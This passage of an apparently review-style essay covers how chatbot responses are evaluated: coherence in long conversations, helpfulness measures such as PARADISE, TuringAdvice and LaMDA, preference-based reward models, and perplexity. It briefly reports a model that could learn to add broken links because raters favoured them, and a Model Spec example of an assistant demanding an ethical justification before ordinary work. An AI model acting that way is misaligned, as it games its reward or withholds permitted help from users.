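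Mendonça and colleagues also had three experts read 100 short conversations written by GPT-3.5. None of the experts found fluency errors in any conversation, but they found some problems with coherence and common sense. The researchers conclude that evaluators should concentrate on those two qualities instead of fluency and relevance. But the experts did not rate relevance, so the experiment directly supports only the claim about fluency.

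The same researchers' larger 2025 study fills this gap. They had eight open models converse with simulated users in six languages, which produced 35,927 usable conversations, and used GPT-4.1 to mark the faults. In every language except German, fewer than 5% of conversations contained an irrelevant response. In the 2022 study of four chatbots, 10–20% of individual responses had been irrelevant. The improvement is larger than the difference between these percentages, because the 2025 figure includes any conversation with even one irrelevant response.

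When faults are this rare, telling two systems apart takes far more ratings. Suppose one system is irrelevant in 20% of its responses and another in 10%. With about 200 rated responses from each, a standard significance test has an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates are 2% and 1%, the test needs about 2,300 responses from each for the same chance, even though one system still makes half as many mistakes as the other.

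The 2025 results may overstate or understate how often models make mistakes. Mendonça and colleagues used small and medium-sized models, and stronger ones probably make fewer mistakes. But the study also capped conversations at 10 turns, and its simulated users were cooperative and seldom complained about a bad response. Real users may be less forgiving and harder to follow.

### Failures in longer conversations

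A defender of coherence can reply that short tests miss important faults. Finch and colleagues had already seen this in 2022, when they dropped two chatbots after a pilot. Both could write reasonable single responses, but students rated their 30-turn conversations 1.9 and 1.1 out of 5.

Newer models still do worse when a user reveals a request gradually. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, took 750 questions that require several facts to answer and split each into a series of clues. They asked each question in its original form, with all the clues in one message, and with one clue per turn. Comparing the first two shows the effect of rewording, and comparing the last two shows the effect of spreading the clues across turns. They ran 1.5 million simulated conversations with ten models, most of them connected to a system that searched for relevant documents.

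With search, answers were on average 11.7% worse when the clues arrived over several turns than when the model got the original question. Without search, the drop was 17%. Results also varied 47% more from one run to the next, although the best runs stayed about as good. Rewording alone caused part of the loss, so the conversational format doesn't explain all of it. Eight of the ten models were open models with roughly 4 to 70 billion parameters, and the drop may be smaller for the strongest assistants.

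Other studies have had similar results. Handa and Azad cite earlier work by Laban and colleagues, who found an average drop of 39% across six other kinds of task. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on clinical questions and found that performance fell by an average of up to 30% when they presented the possible answers over several turns instead of all at once. Some models that had rightly declined to choose an answer later accepted a wrong suggestion about as readily as a correct one.

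These studies measured whether answers were correct, not whether raters would find them coherent. How far they support coherence as a criterion depends on why the models fail, and researchers disagree about that. According to *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026), Laban and colleagues attribute the failures to models trying to answer before the user has given all the details. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that models' earlier responses often distract them, and that performance on mathematics problems partly recovers when those responses are removed from the context. If a model keeps to an early guess that a later detail has ruled out, it contradicts the conversation, and a careful onlooker can see the fault.

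Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue instead that the models misread what the user wants. A response might then follow sensibly from the transcript and still answer a question the user did not mean to ask. An onlooker could rate that response as coherent, and only the user would know that it answered the wrong question.

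## The view that a good response helps the user with a task

People who talk to an assistant usually want something from it, such as directions home or a film to watch that evening. Some researchers therefore judge a response by whether it helps the user get what they want.

### The case for helpfulness

People speak and write to get things done, and Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2020) base their evaluation in *TuringAdvice* on this. They cite the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who linked the meaning of words to their use, and language teachers, who often assess learners by how well they can use the language. Because a machine has no human needs, they propose judging it by how well it serves a person who cares about the outcome. For example, if a program orders dinner for someone, that person can judge it by whether they enjoy the dish.

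A response can be fluent, relevant and human-like without helping the user with a task. In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) imagine someone who asks how to throw a ball and is told to pick it up and then throw it. The answer is sensible and specific, so it passes the two tests Google used for Meena. Thoppilan and colleagues use the example to argue that raters should also judge how interesting a response is. But someone who wanted to learn to throw would probably just call the answer useless.

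Some failures are harder to see. Suppose a user asks for a good science fiction film to watch that evening, and the system suggests *Interstellar*, adding that the ending is worth staying up for. The suggestion is on topic, follows from the request and sounds like something a friend might say. However, it does not help, because the user saw the film last month and disliked it, and nothing in the transcript shows this.

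On this view, the person with the need should judge the response. If a system recommends *Interstellar*, an onlooker can check that the film exists and is science fiction, but only the user knows whether they want to see it. *Beyond Turing* (Eskenazi, Mehri et al., 2019) gives a similar example from industry, where inspectors use a spoken assistant to record equipment readings. A new inspector needs to hear which gauge to read and which button to hold down. Those instructions would slow down an inspector who has done the job for decades and only wants to enter the number without looking away from the equipment.

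Eskenazi and colleagues suggest replacing the question of whether a computer can think with "Can the computer serve?" In their view, a system that opens a conversation with "How may I help you?" should end it by asking "Have I helped you?" They add that the answer is most valuable when the user personally needs what the system offers. In one recorded conversation, a paid tester with no personal stake in the result asked a restaurant system for Eritrean food. The system asked whether they wanted any kind of food, and they said yes. Eskenazi and colleagues imagine that someone who wanted Eritrean food would have objected and explained that it is like Ethiopian food.

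A defender of relevance can reply that suggesting *Interstellar* was reasonable because the user never mentioned having seen it, so marking the system down seems harsh. But a better system might have asked what the user had already seen, or suggested three films instead of one. Bad luck will still affect individual ratings, though it should even out when developers compare two systems over many users.

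Conversations without a task are a bigger problem for this view. Eskenazi and colleagues extend their closing question to cover them, so that a game helps if the user enjoyed it and a chatbot helps if it provided companionship. The criterion then applies to every conversation, but it becomes vague. If "helped" includes anything a person might like about a conversation, a helpfulness rating is hardly different from a general opinion. The argument is strongest when the user wants something definite and can tell whether they got it.

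### PARADISE

*PARADISE* (Walker, Litman and colleagues, 1997) presented a formula that combined success at a task with users' opinions. It started from an earlier comparison of two spoken systems that gave train times. One system checked the details with explicit questions, such as whether the user wanted to go from Trento to Milan. The other checked them within its next question, for example by asking what time the user wanted to leave Merano for Milan. The first system succeeded more often, but its conversations were about twice as long, and the comparison gave no way to tell whether success or speed mattered more.

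Walker and colleagues solved this by relying on users' satisfaction. The researcher first lists the details a conversation must convey, which for a train enquiry are the departure city, the arrival city, the part of the day and the time of the train. Task success is how well the details exchanged in the conversation match this list. It is measured with kappa, which corrects for matches expected by chance, so that a system with an easy task gains no advantage from guessing.

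The researcher then counts the costs of the conversation, such as its length or the number of utterances spent repairing misunderstandings. Finally, users fill in a satisfaction survey. The formula is

performance = α × N(task success) − [w₁ × N(first cost) + w₂ × N(second cost) + …]

N converts each quantity to the number of standard deviations it lies above or below the average, so that a formula can combine seconds, utterances and kappa. A linear regression finds the weights α, w₁, w₂ and so on that best predict users' satisfaction.

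Walker and colleagues illustrate the method with made-up data from 16 users, eight for each system.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average satisfaction, from 1 to 6 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Average task success (kappa) | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Average number of repair utterances | 27 | 10.1 |

The regression gives task success a weight of 0.40 and repairs a weight of 0.78. The total number of utterances drops out because it rises and falls almost exactly with the number of repairs. System A's average task success is 0.24 standard deviations above the average for all 16 users, and its repairs are 0.69 above. System B is equally far below on both. So

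performance of A = (0.40 × 0.24) − (0.78 × 0.69) ≈ −0.44

performance of B = (0.40 × −0.24) − (0.78 × −0.69) ≈ 0.44

System B scores higher even though it gets fewer details right, because these imaginary users mind repairs more than they value accuracy. With so few users, the difference just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The same weights can score part of a conversation. Walker and colleagues apply them to the stretch where each system corrects the departure city, again with invented figures, and get −0.28 for System A and 0.45 for System B. A developer could use such scores to choose a way of correcting mistakes without changing anything else. Once the weights are known, the developer can also estimate satisfaction from the transcripts without a new survey. But Walker and colleagues warn that weights from one task may not apply to another.

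PARADISE's measure of task success also has a limitation that matters for helpfulness, since it treats every correct solution as equally good. A system that finds a slow local train scores the same as one that finds the express. A system also gets no extra credit for adding useful information the user didn't ask for, such as a warning that the last train back leaves early. Walker and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest substituting a measure designed for the particular task.

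A single set of weights also describes the average user. According to *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019), experiments showed that PARADISE could predict users' ratings but could not distinguish between different groups of users. A commuter and a tourist, for example, might want very different things from a timetable service. *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021) nonetheless describes PARADISE as still a widely used baseline. The method also comes closer than many later studies to asking the person who used the system, although its users act out scenarios written by the researcher and don't have needs of their own.

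### TuringAdvice

PARADISE depends on a list of correct details, and no such list exists for questions like how to deal with a difficult teacher. Zellers and colleagues designed TuringAdvice for these questions. A model reads a real person's account of a problem and writes advice. It passes if its advice is at least as helpful to that person as advice from people.

They had two reasons for not using the standard tests of language understanding. One was that models already did well on them. T5, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, had scored above people on one well-known set of tests and close to people on a harder set. The other reason comes from information theory:

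I(A; Y) ≤ H(Y)

Here Y is the correct answer to a test question and A is what the model extracts from the question. I(A; Y) is the information that A provides about the answer, and H(Y) is the total information in the answer. If a question has four equally likely options, H(Y) is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. Because so little information is enough to choose correctly, a model may rely on accidental clues, such as a word that appears more often in right answers, instead of the question's meaning. Such clues are less useful for written advice, which can take far more than four forms.

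The situations came from the website Reddit, where people post questions to communities on topics such as relationships, the law and technical support, and readers vote replies up or down. In the main round, Zellers and colleagues took 200 popular situations posted between 28 October and 7 November 2020, too recent to be in the models' training data. For each one, they compared a model's advice with the top-voted human advice.

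Three paid crowd workers judged each comparison without knowing which advice came from a model. Each worker chose the more helpful advice, and the majority vote decided the winner. They also rated the losing advice as slightly helpful, not helpful or dangerous. Evaluating a model cost about $400. A model whose advice was as helpful as the top-voted advice would win half of the comparisons.

| Source of the advice | Preferred to the top-voted human advice | Number of situations |
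|---|---|---|
| Second-best human advice | 41% | 82 of 200 |
| T5 | 14.5% | 29 of 200 |
| Grover, a smaller model | 4.5% | 9 of 200 |
| GPT-3 | 4% | 8 of 200 |
| Old Reddit advice retrieved by matching words | 4% | 8 of 200 |
| Ready-made templates | 2.5% | 5 of 200 |

The top-voted reply is the best advice readers offered, so a capable human adviser would also lose to it more often than not. The second-best human advice won 41% of the time, about three times as often as T5. Zellers and colleagues did not test the advice of a typical Reddit user, which would probably have scored lower than 41%.

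GPT-3 was the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, but the comparison was unfair. Zellers and colleagues had trained T5 further on 600,000 pieces of Reddit advice. They could not do the same with GPT-3 because its developers had not released it for further training, and they could not put worked examples in its prompt because the situations were too long. The gap between T5 and GPT-3 therefore reflects the extra training on advice more than any difference between the models.

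Advice written by a person isn't necessarily helpful if it is about a different problem. The retrieval system, whose advice was written entirely by people, did as well as GPT-3. It searched for the most similar old situation and repeated the top-voted reply. When an employee in New Jersey asked whether an employer could make staff eat in a cold tent, the system returned a reply to someone who had been blackout drunk. Raters judged that about two thirds of the system's advice might help in some other situation.

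T5's response to the same question shows that staying on topic isn't enough either. The worker who asked it had explained that managers must stay on the property for their whole shift, but T5 asked whether there was a reason they couldn't leave. That reply is fluent and relevant, and a careless human reader might well have written it, but the workers who rated the responses judged that it would never be helpful. The top-voted reply explained that New Jersey doesn't require employers to give adults any meal breaks, and suggested discussing heaters with the other managers.

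These scores are for 2020 models, and later results are much better. For Anthropic's paper *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues hired professional writers to compose conversations in which an assistant gave high-quality, helpful and honest responses. Crowd workers compared these responses with those from Anthropic's model and preferred the model's about 57% of the time.

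The 14.5% and 57% figures come from different tests with different requests, so the rise between them doesn't directly measure progress. T5 had to beat the best reply from a whole community, while Bai and colleagues' model had to beat a hired writer's response. Bai and colleagues caution that their result may not represent performance on real tasks. Still, the 57% result means that by 2022 raters could prefer a model to competent people who were trying to be helpful. Models have improved a great deal since then, so neither figure shows how today's assistants compare with human advisers.

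### LaMDA's test of helpfulness

Raters in TuringAdvice could reward advice that sounded good but was wrong. Thoppilan and colleagues used a stricter definition for LaMDA, in which a response counts as helpful only if the user considers it helpful and has checked with a search tool that its information is correct. This would rule out Reply D, which gives the wrong bus time.

"LaMDA: Language Models for Dialog Applications" tests LaMDA in two roles. In one, the model plays Mount Everest and teaches people about the mountain. In the other, it recommends music. The paper compares the finished model with the same model before fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples. The fine-tuning used ratings of quality and safety, and also trained the model to look up factual claims before replying. In each role, both versions started from the same few lines of dialogue that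 set up the role.

Crowd workers held conversations with the four resulting systems, producing 600 turns in total. Other workers, three per response, then labelled each response for helpfulness and for role consistency, meaning whether it looked like something an agent in that role would say.

| System | Helpful | Consistent with its role |
|---|---|---|
| Everest, before fine-tuning | 18% | 85% |
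| Everest, after fine-tuning | 65% | 91% |
| Music, before fine-tuning | 31% | 84% |
| Music, after fine-tuning | 57% | 89% |

Helpfulness rose by 47 percentage points for Everest and 26 for music, while role consistency rose by 6 and 5. If the researchers divided the 600 turns about equally among the four systems, chance could explain the rises in role consistency but not those in helpfulness.

The contrast is somewhat smaller than the comparison suggests, because role consistency had little room to improve. For the music system, fine-tuning removed 38% of the unhelpful responses and 31% of the out-of-role responses, which are fairly similar proportions. For Everest, it removed 57% and 40%.

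The scores before fine-tuning are clearer evidence that a system can play a role well without being helpful. The original Everest system stayed in role in 85% of its responses, but only 18% were helpful. Even if every helpful response was also in role, 67% of the responses were in role but unhelpful. The same calculation gives a minimum of 53% for the music system. In one example, a user asked Everest how tall it was. The original model replied that it was the highest peak on Earth and that the user was probably unworthy of further details. This reply suited the role of a haughty mountain but didn't give the height, which the fine-tuned model gave as over 29,000 feet.

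After fine-tuning, a third or more of the responses were still unhelpful. About 30% of the Everest system's responses contained facts that workers could not trace to a known source. The music system failed to recommend any music in about 9% of its responses, and in about 7% it gave a broken link, which a reader would notice only by clicking it.

### Hired raters in place of the person with the need

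The helpfulness scores in TuringAdvice and LaMDA all come from third parties rather than the people who needed help. In TuringAdvice, crowd workers who did not have the New Jersey worker's problem rated T5's advice, and the worker never saw it. LaMDA's definition refers to what the user considers helpful, but a second group of workers labelled the responses, and the people in the original conversations were themselves paid to talk about music or Everest. How much this matters depends on how closely third-party ratings match users' own, which other experiments have tested.

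Zellers and colleagues hired raters for an ethical reason. They considered posting the models' advice on Reddit and counting the votes, which they describe as in some ways the ideal evaluation. But the people asking for advice had real problems, and someone might mistake a machine's advice for a person's, follow it and come to harm. The raters judged 10% of GPT-3's advice and 3% of T5's to be dangerous, which supports this caution.

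This is a good reason not to post advice in secret, but researchers could still ask the person concerned. They could recruit people who agree to receive advice from a machine, have someone check the advice first, and ask later whether it helped. That would cost more than $400 per model. Posting on Reddit would also have only partly shown whether the advice helped the person who asked for it, because votes come mostly from other readers. Even the top-voted human advice in TuringAdvice was judged by those readers, and nobody asked the original poster whether it worked.

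One advantage of hired raters is that they can compare two pieces of advice on the same problem, while a person in trouble usually follows only one. They can also explain what is wrong with the worse piece. When workers sorted advice into helpful and unhelpful, they agreed fairly well with each other (kappa of 0.69), though the person asking might not have agreed with them.

### Helpfulness as a training target

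Developers also began to use helpfulness to train models, as well as to grade them. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, also from Anthropic, set out to build an assistant that was "helpful, honest, and harmless". They offered some brief notes on the first word. A helpful assistant should:

- make a clear attempt to do the task or answer the question, as concisely as possible, unless this would be harmful;
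- ask for details it needs;
- suggest a better approach if the request is misguided, as when someone wants to build a website in assembly language, a very low-level way of programming.

They also explain why training a model to imitate people is not enough. An assistant that copies human conversation might imply that it can book a flight, because a human assistant could, and leave the user without a ticket. An alternative is to train on preferences, which show a model both what people like more and what they like less. Askell and colleagues compared the two methods on several kinds of task. Learning from preferences worked much better than imitation when answers ranged from worse to better, as summaries do, but made little difference when answers were either right or wrong, as with code that passes or fails its tests. Helpfulness comes in degrees, so it suits training on preferences.

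Bai and colleagues put this into practice the following year. Crowd workers chatted with a model, asked for help with any task that could be done in text, and saw two possible responses at each turn. They chose the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continued from there. The main datasets contained about 118,000 such choices. Bai and colleagues used them to train a reward model, which gives each response a score. The difference between two scores corresponds to a predicted preference:

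probability that people choose the first response = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−Δ)

where Δ is the first response's score minus the second's. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. Suppose the reward model scores Reply C, which told the stranded traveller about the right bus, two points above Reply A, which only sympathised. The predicted probability that people choose C is then 1 ÷ (1 + e^−2), or about 88%. When Bai and colleagues compared such predictions with workers' actual choices about helpfulness, they matched closely. They then trained the assistant to produce responses with higher scores.

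In this method, whatever the raters mean by "helpful" becomes the assistant's goal. Bai and colleagues chose not to define the word and mostly let raters interpret it as they saw fit. They reasoned that human feedback is most valuable where people have strong intuitions that are hard to write down as rules. They also hoped that a large and varied set of judgements would be as valuable as a smaller, more carefully checked one.

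This choice made the data depend heavily on a few people's judgment. When Bai and colleagues reviewed their workers, about 20 of them had produced roughly 80% of the data. The researchers had selected workers for the quality of their writing and the variety of their conversations, without checking whether they agreed about helpfulness. Researchers and workers later chose the same response only about 63% of the time, on a sample that included choices about harm as well as helpfulness. Corrected for the 50% agreement expected by chance, that is (0.63 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or 0.26.

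Collecting thousands of choices tends to cancel out random differences between raters, but not the habits they share. Bai and colleagues told workers that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to check many facts, and workers often preferred responses with links that did not work. A model trained on those choices could learn to include links whether or not they work.

This procedure is closer to the original argument than TuringAdvice or LaMDA in one respect, which is that the workers judged responses to their own requests. But they were working for pay, like the tester who settled for any kind of food. Some may have brought problems they cared about, while others probably invented something to ask.

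Helpfulness can't be the only goal of training, because the most helpful response to someone who asks for help planning a bank robbery is a good plan. Bai and colleagues collected a second set of choices, in which workers tried to provoke harmful responses and picked the more harmful of two. A reward model trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance at recognising the less harmful response. A reward model trained on both kinds of choice could learn to favour help for ordinary requests and polite refusals for harmful ones.

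### How developers define helpfulness in 2025 and 2026

Askell and colleagues had already given a second, more demanding definition in an appendix to their 2021 paper, where they wrote that a helpful assistant always tries to do what is in people's best interests. This can differ from what a rater prefers. Someone who has shown an assistant a weak business plan might prefer praise, even if criticism would save them money. Askell and colleagues left open whether an assistant should serve people's preferences, the preferences they would have on reflection, or their wellbeing. Developers' recent documents are largely attempts to answer that question.

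OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. According to *Introducing the Model Spec*, the first draft, from 2024, aimed to help users achieve their goals "by following instructions and providing helpful responses", which is circular as a definition of helpfulness. In the February 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) considers a user who wants help to harm someone. Maximising helpfulness would favour supporting the request, which conflicts with minimising harm. OpenAI addresses this by ranking instructions by authority, so that some of its own rules override the user's wishes.

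The 2025 version also describes good assistance more fully. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* compares the company's models to a human assistant of high integrity, who works to understand the user's goals, clarifies uncertain details and gives critical feedback, but leaves the decision to the user. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives the example of someone who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The assistant should supply the plan, and it breaks the guidelines if it first asks the user to justify the business ethically.

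OpenAI also argues that greater intelligence will not settle what "helpful and safe" means, because the answer depends on the context and on people's values. It commits to optimising responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time spent on the service that does the user no good. Time spent cannot show on its own whether a response helped, because a user may keep talking to an assistant that is useful or to one that still hasn't answered the question.

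Anthropic gives a more detailed definition in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which distinguishes helpfulness from naive instruction-following and from pleasing the user. It lists five things an assistant should consider, most with an example from programming.

| Consideration | Example |
|---|---|
| What the user wants right now | Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from |
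| The goal behind the request | Someone who wants one bug fixed probably wants the whole program to work, so the assistant should mention other bugs it notices |
| Standards the user hasn't stated | The assistant should not switch to a different programming language |
| The user's right to decide | The assistant can disagree with the user's way of fixing a bug but should still fix it that way |
| The user's long-term wellbeing | Someone who fears losing their job over a bug is under stress, and the assistant might consider whether to address it |

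A user can judge the first of these almost at once, but the others may take longer. A programmer might not discover for weeks that the assistant failed to mention a second bug, and might never learn that a different response would have served them better. When users choose between two responses right after reading them, their choice mostly reflects the first consideration. The newer definitions are closer to what people would want from a good adviser, but harder to measure with the ratings that developers have relied on. Users can also be wrong about whether a response improved their results, even on a simple task.

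These definitions weaken the claim that the person with the need should be the only judge. *Claude's Constitution* applies helpfulness to the businesses that build products on Anthropic's models as well as to those products' users. Suppose an airline tells its customer service assistant not to discuss the weather, perhaps to avoid seeming to give official predictions about delays. A passenger asks whether a storm will affect the evening flight. The assistant should follow the airline's instruction and tell the passenger that it can't discuss this. If the assistant then asked "Have I helped you?", the passenger would probably say no, even though the assistant had done what the airline wanted.

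## Whether automatic scores track what people judge good

Human ratings take time and money, so a developer who tries several versions of a model in a day often chooses between them with automatic metrics, which cost little and take minutes. This only works if the responses or systems that score well are also the ones people judge to be good. To check this, researchers compute a score, collect human ratings of the same responses or systems, and measure how closely the two agree.

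### How perplexity works

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Perplexity summarises how much probability the model gave to the tokens that did come next.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". Do the same for every token, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results. This average is the log-perplexity, also known as cross-entropy loss. Perplexity is e raised to that power:

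perplexity = e^(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N)

where p₁ to p_N are the probabilities of the N tokens in the text. The lowest possible value is 1, for a model that was certain of every token and always right. A model that guessed at random from a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens would have a perplexity of 8,000. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among 10 equally likely tokens.

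Suppose the stranded traveller asks how to get home, and a model assigns these invented probabilities to the words of two possible replies.

| Reply | Probability of each word | Calculation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 | (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9)^(−1/3) | 1.4 |
| "Take bus N12 home" | 0.2, 0.1, 0.05, 0.4 | (0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.4)^(−1/4) | 7.1 |

When a traveller asks which bus to take, the unhelpful reply "I don't know" has a much lower perplexity than a helpful reply that gives the bus number. People say "I don't know" in many situations, so it is easy to predict. The bus number is what the traveller most needs to know, but it is also the hardest word in the helpful reply to predict.

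Perplexity would therefore be a poor way to choose between these two replies, but researchers usually use it to compare models. They calculate how well each model predicts what people said to each other in a set of conversations. If someone in those conversations answered "Take bus N12 home", a model with a perplexity of 7.1 on that reply predicted it better than a model with a perplexity of 20. To do so, it must have assigned some probability to the traveller wanting a bus.

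When different models are compared on the same human-written text, low perplexity means that a model is good at predicting what people write, but when one model is used to score different replies, it means only that a reply is predictable.

### Perplexity and the ratings of Meena

The best evidence that perplexity tracks human judgement in conversation comes from Google's Meena study. Adiwardana and colleagues trained versions of the chatbot that differed in size, training length and network design. They measured each version's perplexity on human replies it had not seen in training, and crowd workers rated the replies it generated for sensibleness and specificity. In live conversations, perplexity accounted for 93% of the variation in the average of the two ratings (R² = 0.93). When the versions replied to a fixed set of conversation contexts, it accounted for 94%.

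Perplexity may track sensibleness because predicting what people will say requires some of the same abilities as replying to them sensibly. A model that loses track of the topic, misses a joke or forgets that the speaker dislikes films will assign a low probability to the person's next remark. Specificity followed perplexity just as closely, with an R² of 0.94 on the fixed contexts, compared with 0.93 for sensibleness, even though a model trained to predict likely words might have become blander as it improved.

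The result was also encouraging for developers. Training already works by lowering log-perplexity, so if ratings improve along with it, developers can make better chatbots by continuing to train them the same way. The best version of Meena without extra filtering had a perplexity of 10.2 and an average rating of 72%. Adiwardana and colleagues suggested that a further fall in perplexity might bring the rating up to the human level of 86%, though they said it was unclear whether the trend would continue.

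However, the versions of Meena all learned from the same social media conversations, used the same vocabulary of about 8,000 tokens and chose their replies in the same way. This isolated the effect of perplexity, but it also means the correlation applies to one family of models, and a developer can't assume it would hold between chatbots from different companies. A high R² can also depend on a few weak versions that are far from the rest, as with the correlation between Meena's ratings and human-likeness.

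A chatbot's model only supplies probabilities, and a separate procedure turns them into a reply, so the choice of procedure matters. Adiwardana and colleagues asked one version of Meena "Why do you like the ocean?" and tried two procedures. Beam search looks for the reply with the highest overall probability. Its top ten results were all variations on two replies, "Why don't you like the ocean?" and "I don't like the ocean. I love the ocean." The other procedure drew replies at random according to the model's probabilities. These replies were far less probable but far better, including one about snorkelling and moving to Hawaii to study marine biology.

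Both sets of replies came from a model with a perplexity of 10.2, so perplexity can't explain the difference between them. Nor can it explain Meena's final improvement from 72% to 79%, which was made without changing the model. Adiwardana and colleagues still attribute the better replies partly to low perplexity, because a good model can be sampled more freely than a weak one without producing too much nonsense.

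### Perplexity of single replies

In *How do decoding algorithms distribute information in dialogue responses?*, Venkatraman, He and Reitter (2023) tested whether predictable replies in small talk are better or worse than surprising ones, using GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. They calculated each reply's average surprisal, which is the logarithm of its perplexity. Crowd workers then rated 776 replies, four for each of 194 conversations.

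| Question for the rater | Correlation with average surprisal |
|---|---|
| Is the reply on topic? | −0.13 |
| Does it encourage the conversation to continue? | −0.10 |
| Is it engaging or informative? | −0.01 |

More predictable replies were slightly more likely to be on topic, but surprisal accounted for less than 2% of the variation in any of the ratings. This relationship is much weaker than the one for Meena. The two findings are compatible because a model that predicts people well may give better replies on average even if its most predictable replies are no better than its others.

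Part of the explanation may be that replies at both extremes of probability are bad. Gibberish is improbable, while "I don't know" is highly probable and often useless. Venkatraman and colleagues call the second problem the "likelihood trap", in which the text a model assigns the highest probability is of lower quality. If the best replies fall in the middle, the linear correlation between probability and quality will be close to zero.

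They also examined how much surprise varied from word to word within each reply. Among replies with very low or very high average surprise, raters tended to prefer those in which some words were much more surprising than others. "Take bus N12 home" has this pattern, since most of its information is in the bus number. The finding is tentative because the groups at the extremes contained only 12 to 24 replies each.

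### OpenAI's figures and general ability

Perplexity is again attracting attention as a measure of progress. In November 2026, OpenAI published the log-perplexity of the models it had trained since GPT-3.5. In the accompanying article, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposes using perplexity to compare different developers' models and to inform shared safety standards. Pachocki argues that modern AI's intelligence comes mostly from training models to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large body of text.

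Prediction and compression are equivalent because a good predictor can store text in less space. A token with probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a token the model considered 50% likely takes one bit and one it considered 1% likely takes nearly seven. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects further major abilities at a log-perplexity of around 0.68 to 0.70, which is a perplexity of about 2, or one bit per token.

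The evaluation organisation METR analysed OpenAI's data. Cotra and Denain (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the data cover 13 models, tested on code that OpenAI had kept out of their training. From 2022 until early 2026, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year, a 2% annual fall in perplexity. Since February 2026, log-perplexity has fallen about seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year, a 14% annual fall in perplexity. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI acknowledges testing on a small amount of text.

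These figures support the general idea behind the Meena result, on far more capable models. Raschka finds it striking how well log-perplexity still tracks the performance people perceive in practice, although it measures prediction and not success at tasks. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, likewise notes that models have advanced in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity as their loss has fallen. But OpenAI did not ask people to rate responses for this comparison, and its test text was code. Models also improved in many ways over the same years, so almost any two measures of progress would correlate.

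Models with similar perplexity can differ greatly in capability. Lorica points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in their prediction scores, though they are almost three years apart. Mowshowitz concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, came from later training and the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

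Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates the size of this effect for models with public parameters. The study compares reasoning models released at different times, using a combined benchmark score as the measure of ability. Among models with equal underlying perplexity, ability still rose about half as fast as among the best open models overall (52%, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%). The result was similar whether the test text was code, web pages or a mixture. Ivanov cautions that the result may not apply to leading companies' closed models.

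Perplexity leaves out the stage of training that may matter more for helpfulness. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve in reply to OpenAI. Kaplan notes that loss describes the raw model before reinforcement learning, which teaches it, among other things, to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after the first stage of training. But two assistants built from the same raw model would have the same loss, even if one answered questions and the other ignored them.

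### Why measuring the finished assistant doesn't solve the problem

Developers could instead calculate the finished assistant's perplexity on human conversations, but this score might get worse as the assistant improves. Suppose people in the test conversations often respond to requests for directions with "no idea". Training on preferences should make an assistant less likely to reply like this. It will then assign a lower probability to those human replies, so its perplexity on them will rise, even though users like the assistant better.

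Perplexity also depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Two models might both give the word "timetable" a probability of 4% in some sentence.

| | Tokens | Probabilities | Perplexity per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | timetable | 0.04 | 25 |
| Model Q | time + table | 0.2, 0.2 | 5 |

Model Q looks five times better, though both models predicted the word equally well. Davidmanheim raises this problem about OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word, so they would look better in a simple comparison of perplexity per token. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that even OpenAI's own chart may not correct for the change in tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

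Perplexities from models that split text into tokens differently are easier to compare when calculated per word or per character instead of per token. Meena's training text contained 40 billion words and 61 billion tokens, or about 1.5 tokens per word. If the test conversations had the same ratio, Meena's perplexity of 10.2 per token would be about 35 per word for the same predictions. Neither number can be compared with OpenAI's figures, because small talk and computer code differ in how predictable they are.

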